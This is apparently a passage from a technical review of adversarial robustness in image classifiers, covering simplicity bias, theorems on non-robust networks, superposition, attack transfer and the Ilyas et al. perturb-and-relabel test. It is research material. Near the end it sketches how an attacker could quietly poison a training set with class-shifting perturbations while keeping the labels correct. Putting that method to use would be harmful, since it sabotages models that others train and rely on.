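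One of their datasets has 50 coordinates. On the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five slabs, so separating them takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 coordinates is enough for 100% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a network used by shuffling a coordinate's values across examples, which keeps the values realistic but breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left the predictions unchanged and even the networks' scores essentially the same. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the simple coordinate was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of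 examples, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

The same thing happened with images. Each picture in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four common architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

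This preference can even lower standard accuracy, so usefulness alone does not decide which features a model learns. In another dataset, the best classifier that uses only the simple coordinate is right 95% of the time, while each seven-slab coordinate predicts the label perfectly. Fully connected networks of six sizes still used only the simple coordinate and got 94–95% of test examples right, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

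Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, small random starting weights and the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a wide enough margin. In the theorem's dataset, one coordinate equals the label $y$, a second is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the first coordinate are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the second, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

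A rough calculation shows why. Near the start of training, each weight changes roughly in proportion to the average of $y$ times its coordinate. This average is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, whose −1 and +1 values cancel. The network could learn to use the second coordinate later, but by then the first already classifies the examples, so little loss is left to drive further changes. The XOR pattern has the same disadvantage, since neither patch correlates with the label on its own.

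Ignoring the slabs makes a network easier to attack. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all $d$ coordinates would resist $\ell_2$ perturbations whose size grows with $\sqrt d$, whereas an attacker can fool the trained networks by changing one coordinate. On MNIST-CIFAR, a single perturbation fooled a DenseNet-121 on many images, and 99.3% of that perturbation fell on the digit.

But a simple feature can be robust. With an $\ell_2$ budget below 0.1, no attacker can push the simple coordinate in the 50-coordinate dataset across zero, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate is perfectly robust. Simplicity bias causes fragility when the simple pattern separates the classes by less than the attacker can change. The bias is also hard to test on ordinary photographs, because nobody can shuffle one pattern without changing the others. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity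 Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### Why a wide margin can be fragile

When a linear boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training example. This is also the most robust linear boundary against perturbations of limited $\ell_2$ size. Gradient descent on neural networks has a similar property, but the margin is defined in terms of the weights, and a large margin of this kind doesn't have to mean that the images are far from the boundary.

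Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They assumed gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a logistic or exponential loss. Earlier theorems had shown that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, the direction of its weight vector $\theta$ approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

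$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output. Training therefore tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights, although it may not find the smallest.

An example from their paper shows how small weights can conflict with robustness. It has 784 training examples in 784 dimensions, each lying along a different axis at length $\sqrt{784}=28$. Half are labeled positive and half negative. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per example and output exactly +1 or −1 on the training data.

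| | Network with thresholds | Network without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Input to unit $j$ | $2x_j\cdot x/784-1$ | $x_j\cdot x/784$ |
| Sum of squared weights | 1,572 | 785 |
| $\ell_2$ perturbation | none below 14 changes the class | one of 2.83 changes the class |

In the first network, the −1 acts as a threshold that keeps every unit off except the one for the current example, and a small perturbation can't switch the others on. In the second network, the other units sit exactly at zero, so the attacker can slightly activate all 392 units of the wrong class. Each contributes little, but together they outweigh the correct unit. The thresholds make the first network robust, but they account for almost all of its extra squared weight, so a preference for small weights favours the second network.

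The theorem covers every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. It requires that the examples have length $\sqrt d$ and be nearly orthogonal, that each class make up at least a fixed share of them, and that the number of examples $m$ be small relative to $d$. Under these conditions, a network exists that resists perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt d$, but gradient flow ends in a network that a perturbation of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ can fool.

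The proof uses the fact that, under the first-order conditions, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. In positive units, which raise the output, positive examples enter this sum with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign; in negative units, which lower the output, the signs are reversed. The attacker adds up all the training examples, each multiplied by its label, and moves a positive example a short way against this sum. Because the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, their contributions hardly cancel, so the move lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative unit. The first part of the move brings the inputs of inactive negative units up to zero, and the rest lowers the output from 1 to −1 or less.

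In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows, one such perturbation still changed the class of every example at or near the margin. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set. But the labels were random, so no feature was useful over the distribution and the networks could only memorise. Fragility on memorised examples doesn't show that a network relies on predictive but fragile patterns.

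Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this limitation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by proving a similar result for test examples. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. All examples in a cluster share a label, and each class has a substantial share of the clusters. If there are at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, but not an enormous number, a network that satisfies the first-order conditions classifies new examples well. But a perturbation of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes its answer on nearly all of them, even though there is a network that is robust to perturbations on the scale of $\sqrt d$.

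Their intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. An example from one cluster carries information only in that cluster's direction, but the classifier responds to changes in all $k$ directions. The table gives the size of the $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to change the predicted class in an idealised case with $d=10{,}000$, no noise and centres exactly at right angles.

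| Clusters | Linear classifier | One unit with a threshold per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | at least 50 |
| 25 | 20 | at least 50 |
| 100 | 10 | at least 50 |
| 400 | 5 | at least 50 |

The centres are 141 apart in every row, so the data don't become harder to separate. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU networks, though not linear, also respond in all $k$ directions. They also note that when the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate and robust to perturbations on the scale of $\sqrt d$, so a different learning rule would give a robust model on the same data.

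### Finer labels and longer training

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent step by step on similar clustered data in *Feature Averaging*. They proved that, after a finite number of steps, each hidden unit's weights are close to a multiple of the average of the cluster centres in its class. The proof makes strong assumptions: exactly perpendicular centres, small starting weights, a fixed output layer and a dimension that grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. The same averaging also appeared in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than $k^{10} = 10^{10}$.

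*Feature Averaging* also proves that more detailed labels change the result. If the network learns to predict which of the $k$ clusters an example belongs to, each unit aligns with one cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. To test this on photographs, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten labels, then tested both on the two-group task. The network trained on ten labels stayed more accurate as the PGD attack budget grew, and the same happened on MNIST.

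A network trained with two labels gains nothing by separating a car from a bird if both belong to the same group, but with ten labels it has to separate them. The finer labels don't force the network to be robust, though. *Feature Averaging* constructs a network that predicts all $k$ clusters correctly and is still fragile, although gradient descent finds a more robust one.

The networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments relied on one coordinate and ignored the others, instead of averaging in this way, because the data were different. In the main dataset of those experiments, one coordinate was enough to classify every example. In the clustered data, no single centre is enough, but one nearly linear rule works for all the clusters. In both cases, training produces a simple function rather than a more complex one that would be more robust.

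Even when gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it may take too long to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a ReLU network with two hidden units, trained on two points at −1 and 1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0, but for almost all starting weights the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, the distance after a thousand steps halves by about a million steps and halves again by about a trillion. Results about where training ends up may therefore be a poor guide to a network trained for only a few hundred passes through the data.

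### Architecture and augmentation

The theorems about fragile networks depend on the ReLU unit. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a result by Min and Vidal that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version leads gradient flow to robust solutions in shallow networks trained on clustered data. Changing one component of the architecture can change whether the solution is robust, at least in these simple settings.

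Much of the evidence from photographs concerns texture and shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified these images by shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified them by texture. The researchers then repainted the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the class. The same architecture trained on these images relied much more on shape, so the texture bias was not a fixed property of the architecture.

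Neither texture nor shape is inherently robust or non-robust. A coarse, high-contrast texture can survive a perturbation that erases a faint outline, so a model that relies more on shape doesn't necessarily have higher robust accuracy. Measuring robust accuracy requires attacking the model.

Other researchers have studied image frequency. A Fourier transform separates an image into gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and rapid ones, such as fine grain. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that Jo and Bengio sharply reduced convolutional networks' test performance just by applying a Fourier filter to the training images. This suggests that the networks depend heavily on surface statistics that the filter changes.

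The same paper cites work by Rahaman and colleagues showing that networks learn "low-frequency functions" first. "Frequency" here refers to how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, not to the level of detail in the image. A linear feature with a checkerboard of positive and negative weights is a low-frequency function in this sense, but it responds only to the finest detail in the image. A preference for low-frequency functions is therefore compatible with heavy use of fine detail. Goh found that directions in CIFAR-10 with high spatial frequency were less robust than those with low spatial frequency, so reliance on fine detail is a plausible cause of fragility, though Goh's analysis covered only linear features.

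Batch normalisation, a common network component, rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz and colleagues (2021) found that batch normalisation raises standard accuracy but lowers robustness, and they attribute both effects to greater use of non-robust features. If they are right, engineers who choose components by standard accuracy alone can make a classifier less robust without noticing.

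Augmentation affects which features are useful to learn, because a feature that changes under random crops or flips is a poor guide to the label during training. Crawford and colleagues tested this by applying the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from training to two sets of adversarial images for the same network. The network still chose the attacker's class 95.1% of the time for ordinary PGD examples, but only 3.9% of the time for examples designed not to fool other networks. For the latter, it returned to the original class 85.7% of the time. Ordinary attacks thus seem to change features that survive augmentation, as expected of features that the network learned because they predict the label.

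### The training objective

Supervised training rewards a network for predicting labels, while self-supervised training uses no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling it fills in hidden parts of an image, and in diffusion training it removes added noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares all four kinds of training and judges features by what a network can learn from them.

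They used two altered versions of CIFAR-10. The robust version was built to preserve the features of an adversarially trained network. In the non-robust version, only a small perturbation in each image is related to the image's label. They trained a linear classifier on each version and divided its accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy of one trained on normal images. This ratio is the "relative usefulness" of the features.

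The lowest relative usefulness across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues, who used only supervised training, had reported similar plain accuracies of 85.4% for robust features and 82.3% for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 in supervised training but only 0.141 in diffusion training. For robust features, the figures were 0.880 and 0.861.

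Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, not real features. They argue that a truly useful feature, such as one people rely on, should help with many tasks. They compare non-robust features to backdoor patterns, meaningless marks that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates them with a class.

Another experiment in the same paper points to a different conclusion. The researchers created non-robust datasets by attacking models trained with each self-supervised objective, then trained new models on these datasets. The table shows the new models' accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

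| Objective used to make the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked image | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In every row, the features work best for the objective that produced them, although for masked images the lead over contrastive learning is only about half a percentage point. A supervised learner can barely use the contrastive features that give a contrastive learner 60% accuracy. It is more natural to say that a feature's usefulness depends on the learner than to call a feature unreal because it transfers poorly between objectives, since by that standard every objective has unreal features.

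The training objectives explain much of the gap. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image contains a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5, the limit that Li, Wang and colleagues used, and nothing else in the image predicts the label. Supervised training rewards a model for using the perturbation because it helps predict the label. A model trained to reconstruct images could leave the perturbation out and add only $0.5^2/3072$, or about 0.00008, to its average squared error per colour value. Reconstruction therefore rewards the model very little for encoding the perturbation, even though it carries the same information about the label.

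The experiments are also consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' definition, under which a function that correlates with the label is useful even if no self-supervised method would learn it. But they rule out the stronger idea that any competent learner would discover the same non-robust features in the same images.

Li, Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they made adversarial examples with one model and tested them on others. The examples transferred well between three supervised architectures, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3, but poorly between models trained with different objectives. The masked-image and diffusion models also differed from the supervised ResNet in architecture, so the poor transfer may not be due to the objective alone. But the supervised and contrastive models both used a ResNet, and transfer between them was still poor.

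Part of the separation comes from how the attacker searches. One classifier had 78.51% accuracy with no attack and 70.31% under an attack on the full contrastive objective. Removing the augmentation and an extra output layer from the attack lowered accuracy to 59.76%, and pushing the representation as far as possible from its original value lowered it to 33.20%. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.78%. A model that resists an attack on one objective may therefore still have fragile features that another attack would exploit.

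### Features that share dimensions

The way a network stores features might also make it fragile. A layer with 100 units can represent at most 100 features in directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more, some directions must overlap, and a change in one feature also changes the measured value of others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and the unwanted effect interference.

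A small calculation shows how interference can stay hidden until someone attacks. Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The overlap between two directions is typically about 0.1. On an ordinary image only a few features are active, say the one being read and five others, each with value 1. The five others then disturb the reading by about $0.1\times\sqrt5=0.22$, which is too little to hide a value of 1. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.02 can choose the sign of each change so that all the disturbances add up. The average size of an overlap is about 0.08, so the reading falls by

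$$999\times 0.08\times 0.02\approx 1.6,$$

which turns a value of 1 into −0.6. The feature itself has changed by at most 0.02.

This kind of interference resembles Goh's mixtures, in which a robust signal becomes fragile because the model adds something irrelevant to it. The interference would give the network a useful, non-robust feature even if every pattern in the data were robust. Storing fewer features, or giving them separate directions, would remove the weakness.

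Two papers from 2025 propose superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, changed the amount of superposition in small artificial models and found that robustness changed with it. They also tested the reverse in a ResNet-18 and found that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability in synthetic settings and reported consistent results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

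The evidence is stronger for the artificial models than for the image classifiers. The intervention on the ResNet-18 was adversarial training, which could affect robustness and superposition separately. Superposition also can't be the only cause of fragility, since the linear classifiers in the Tsipras model are fragile even though they have no hidden features to store.

### How much depends on chance

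*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli et al., 2022) compared the decision regions of networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. The regions were very similar, especially for convolutional networks. If networks stored features in arbitrary directions, two training runs might be expected to have different weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the similarity is compatible with superposition because the data influence how features share dimensions, so similar training can produce similar interference.

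The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues also predict that the same perturbation will fool different networks. The perturbation in their proofs depends on the data and not on the starting weights, so it fools every network that gradient flow could reach. In experiments, Shah and colleagues found practically the same universal perturbation, a single change that fools a model on many inputs, even across fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

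The features a model uses therefore depend much more on the learner than on chance. Retraining with only a new random seed is unlikely to make a fragile classifier robust, but changing the objective or the labels can change what the model learns from the same images.

Chance does affect some individual mistakes. Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether the perturbations also affected four copies trained from other random seeds. When only small perturbations were allowed, a sizeable share of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the copies. The researchers call these attacks adversarial bugs because they exploit blind spots of one trained model rather than features that predict the label. When larger perturbations were allowed, most attacks affected the copies too. The researchers caution that the comparison may fail for architectures and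 datasets where performance varies a lot between training runs.

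## How to test whether non-robust features alone can solve a task

Ordinary images contain both robust and non-robust features, so the accuracy of a model trained on them doesn't measure how well a model could do with non-robust features alone. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the robust features are either unrelated to the label or associated with the wrong class. They trained new models on these sets and tested them on ordinary photographs.

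### Perturb, relabel, retrain

The procedure has six steps.

1. Train a classifier on the original training set with standard training. This is the source model.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule. The rule moves each class to the next one in the list, and the last class to the first.
3. Run PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the source model assign the image to the target class.
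4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label, and discard the true label.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the stored images, again with standard training.
6. Test the new model on the original test set, with unmodified images and correct labels.

Random targets produce the random-label set, and the fixed rule produces the shifted-label set. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps and limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, shifts each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. After this change, a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, but the fixed rule labels it "deer".

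Random targets make the visible content of the images useless for predicting the label. Cats get each of the ten labels about equally often, so recognising ears or whiskers does not help a model predict the label. The perturbation is the main predictor left.

The fixed rule is a harsher test. Every cat image is now labelled "deer", so robust features that identify cats predict the training labels perfectly but predict the wrong class on the test set. A model that learned only these features would classify every cat as a deer and score close to zero. If the new model does well on ordinary images, it must have learned from the perturbations, even though it could have fitted the training labels with robust features.

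### Accuracy on ordinary images

Ilyas and colleagues ran the procedure on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table shows the new models' accuracy on unmodified test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
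| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted-label model reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though none of its training pictures were correctly labelled. This result is good evidence that these datasets contain useful non-robust features and that a model can learn enough from them to classify ordinary images far better than chance.

This doesn't mean that ordinary models rely only on non-robust features. A model trained on the random-label set has little else to use. A model trained on the shifted-label set could also use robust features, but each image in that set went through 100 steps of PGD to make the source model classify it as the target class. The images may therefore contain stronger non-robust features of that class than real photographs of it do.

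The Restricted ImageNet figures should also be compared with a different baseline from one in nine. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original categories, so if each category has the same number of test images, a classifier that always predicts "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. The new models' training did not favor this strategy, though, because random targets spread the labels evenly over the nine classes, and under the fixed rule no picture of a dog has the label "dog".

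To find out what the shifted-label model had learned, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against test labels shifted by the same rule. It gave the shifted class for 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the correct class for 43.7%, and neither for the remaining 40%. The model had evidently learned from both robust and non-robust features, and the non-robust ones had more influence.

They then repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained source model. Small perturbations usually don't change such a model's prediction, so perturbations computed on it should contain few non-robust features of the target class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 25.2% after training on the random-label set and 5.8% after training on the shifted-label set. The model trained on the shifted-label set predicted the shifted class for 65.5% of test images, as one would expect if it had learned to label cats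 as deer. Relabelling alone therefore doesn't produce the higher accuracy in the first experiment.

Checking many settings on the same test set can inflate results. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also tested their models on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set for the same ten classes. The random-label model got 55% accuracy and the shifted-label model got 44%, so the effect isn't an accident of the original test images.

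Crawford and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels. The first figure is close to the original result, but the second is about ten percentage points lower than the original. Augmentation may explain some of that gap, because Ilyas and colleagues used none on the shifted-label set, whereas the standard recipe of Crawford and colleagues includes it. Both results are far above chance, but the exact accuracy on a shifted-label set clearly depends on how one builds the set and trains on it.

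### How a perturbation can teach a class

Kumano and colleagues have since developed a theory of learning from adversarial perturbations, but a linear classifier is enough to show how a model can learn to recognise deer from pictures of cats.

Take the noise-free dataset from earlier, in which a strong coordinate equals the label $y$ and each of 100 weak coordinates equals $0.3y$. Standard training gave every coordinate a positive weight. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.6 who wants the source model to answer $t$ therefore adds $0.6t$ to every coordinate. With two classes, the shifted label is always the opposite of the true one, so $y=-t$. After the attack,

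$$\text{strong coordinate}=-t+0.6t=-0.4t,\qquad \text{each weak coordinate}=-0.3t+0.6t=0.3t.$$

Every stored example is $t$ times the same vector, $(-0.4,\,0.3,\dots,0.3)$, so gradient descent from zero ends with weights proportional to that vector. On an unmodified test example, the score in favour of the correct class is

$$-0.4\times 1+100\times 0.3\times 0.3=8.6.$$

The new model gets every ordinary example right. It learned the wrong sign for the strong coordinate, but the hundred weak coordinates outweigh this mistake.

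With a budget of 0.2, the new model instead gets every ordinary example wrong. The strong coordinate becomes $-0.8t$ and each weak one $-0.1t$, so the score on ordinary examples is $-0.8-3=-3.8$. An attack this small also can't change the source model's answer. The same thing seems to have happened in the experiment with a robust source model, where the perturbations couldn't reverse the features and the new model mostly learned the shifted labels.

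### Robust features in the random-label set

A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still change it slightly. Ilyas and colleagues knew this might give the random-label set a weak robust signal, and Goh (2019) measured this signal in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a feature that returns 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by at most 0.1. This feature is robust. When images are labeled at random, its average correlation with the label is zero, but the attack shifts the feature by 0.1 toward the assigned label, which raises the correlation to 0.1.

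This faint signal can greatly affect test accuracy. The stored values of the feature are 1.1 and −0.9 for images labeled "cat", and 0.9 and −1.1 for images labeled "dog". A linear classifier with no offset and a positive weight on the feature gets only half of these stored images right. On unmodified images, where the feature is exactly 1 or −1, the same classifier is always right. So high test accuracy doesn't mean the leaked signal was strong.

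Goh took ten linear features, one for each class, from a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10. He trained a linear classifier on these features alone. It got 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set.

Goh compared the 23.5% with 88%, but the 88% is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. He also described 23.5% as a weak lower bound, since a deep network could use non-linear robust features too. The 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got with a robust source model is also consistent with leakage, because that model's perturbations should contain few non-robust features but still gave an accuracy well above 10%.

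The boundary between robust and non-robust features differs slightly between the two papers. Goh checked robustness at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, while Ilyas and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 sets with a budget of 0.5. Some of Goh's features may be robust at 0.25 but not at 0.5.

The shifted-label set is much less affected by this problem. In the cat and dog example, the fixed rule gives the feature a correlation of −1 with the label, and the attack raises that correlation only to −0.9. A classifier that uses the feature still learns the wrong association and misclassifies ordinary images. Goh's below-chance accuracy of 6.81% is consistent with this. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on the shifted-label set. Engstrom and colleagues said that concern about leakage was one of the main reasons they built that set. The shifted-label version is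 the safer choice for anyone running only one version of the test, even though its accuracies are lower.

### Attacks that transfer and attacks that don't

If two models have learned similar non-robust features, an attack that fools one model by changing those features should transfer, meaning that it also fools the other. The similarity should also make it easier for the second model's architecture to learn from perturbations computed on the first model.

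Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. They also trained ordinary models with the same architectures and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. Architectures that learned more from the shifted-label set were also easier to fool, even when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the target class. But five architectures are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many ways besides the features they learn.

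Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, provided a more direct test by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the perturbations. He attacked a ResNet-18, $f$, with the help of ten other ResNet-18s, $f_i$, trained from different random starting weights. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, his attack minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i,x,y)].$$

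The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class. The second pushes the other ten models towards the true class, so the attack has to find a weakness that only $f$ has. Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on new ResNet-18s that were not used in the attack. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, his attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images but transferred to a new model on only 0.8%. Ordinary PGD fooled $f$ on 99.6% and transferred on 52.1%. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, his attack transferred on 1.7% of images and PGD on 82.5%.

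He next built shifted-label sets from both kinds of perturbation. The table gives his results alongside the original ones. Each row shows how often the new model predicted the correct class and how often it predicted the shifted class on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

| Perturbations in the shifted-label set | Correct class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
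| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The non-transferring perturbations taught the new models almost nothing about the correct classes. However, the second term in Nakkiran's loss may strengthen the features of the true class, which the fixed rule pairs with a wrong label, so the low accuracy could come from misleading features rather than a lack of useful ones. Random labels remove most of this problem, because the true class no longer predicts the label. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted labels. The random-label result is close to the 10% expected from guessing, so these perturbations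 seem to contain almost nothing that a new model can use.

Adversarial examples can therefore exist without changing any useful non-robust feature, and a positive result with PGD perturbations can't show that every adversarial example works the same way. Nakkiran concluded that PGD tends to find features but that bugs are abundant too. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist but replied that models would still be vulnerable through their non-robust features if the bugs were fixed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between non-robust features and transfer, because models learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

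Their argument that models trained on the shifted-label set prefer the non-robust features is less secure. They based it on the models predicting the correct class more often than the shifted class, 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's own PGD experiments, the correct class led by only about six points with an $\ell_2$ attack, and the shifted class led by almost 17 points with an $\ell_\infty$ attack. All three PGD sets contained learnable non-robust features, but which kind of feature had more influence depended on the experimental settings.

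Nakkiran also showed that a model can be fragile even when no non-robust feature in the data predicts the label. He generated images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two colours perfectly even if an attacker may change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels was so fragile that a change of 0.01 reversed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust model. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a function that changes sharply between nearly identical images, which Nakkiran suggests made it fragile.

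An attacker could use perturbations that models do learn from to sabotage a training set. Because the classes are interchangeable in the procedure, Nakkiran reasoned that the attacker could perturb each image towards the next class and leave its label correct, so the dataset's owner would see only correctly labelled pictures. From the original CIFAR-10 result, he inferred that a model trained on these images would give the previous class in the list for 43.7% of ordinary test images, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

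### Does the new model only copy the old one?

When an attack succeeds, the stored image's label matches the source model's prediction for that image. The new model is therefore trained to reproduce the predictions of a source model that was already accurate on ordinary images. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the new model might merely be copying the source model, as in distillation, a standard technique for training one model to imitate another.

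Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new model can't be copying the source model's weights, because the experiment also works when the two models have different architectures. They agreed that it may learn the same features, and said this was their hypothesis. In their view, even ordinary training copies features in this sense, from the people who labelled the images. They also argued that copying features through perturbations would fail if the perturbations didn't change features that help with classification.

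In Nakkiran's experiments, what the new models learned depended on what the perturbations contained, not just on whether the labels matched the source model's answers. His non-transferring attacks succeeded on about 99% of images, so the labels matched those answers almost perfectly, but the new models gave the correct class for less than 3% of ordinary images.

Wallace's objection does limit what a negative result can show. The procedure can only reveal features that the source model has learned and the new model can learn. The self-supervised models discussed earlier, for example, made little use of perturbations from supervised ones. A failed test may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two models, so it isn't good evidence that the dataset lacks useful non-robust features.

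### The test on medical images

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of animals and vehicles. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applied the random-label test to five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection. The datasets include CT, X-ray, ultrasound and microscope images of tissue.

For each dataset, they trained a WideResNet and perturbed the training images it classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They then trained a second WideResNet on the relabelled images. Because some diagnoses are much more common than others, they reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

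The new models did clearly better than chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST (tissue images), balanced accuracy was 59.24%, compared with about 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar when the researchers doubled the budget to 8/255, although some accuracies fell.

Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leaked robust features could explain part of the accuracy on tissue images. The X-ray result may be stronger because PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes. If the target always differs from the true class, each image has only one possible target. The random-label set is then a shifted-label set, in which robust features lead to the wrong diagnosis.

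They also trained models adversarially, to discourage them from using non-robust features. On ordinary test images, balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Across the five datasets, the drop ranged from about 2 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that the non-robust features were helping, although adversarial training can also change a model in other ways.

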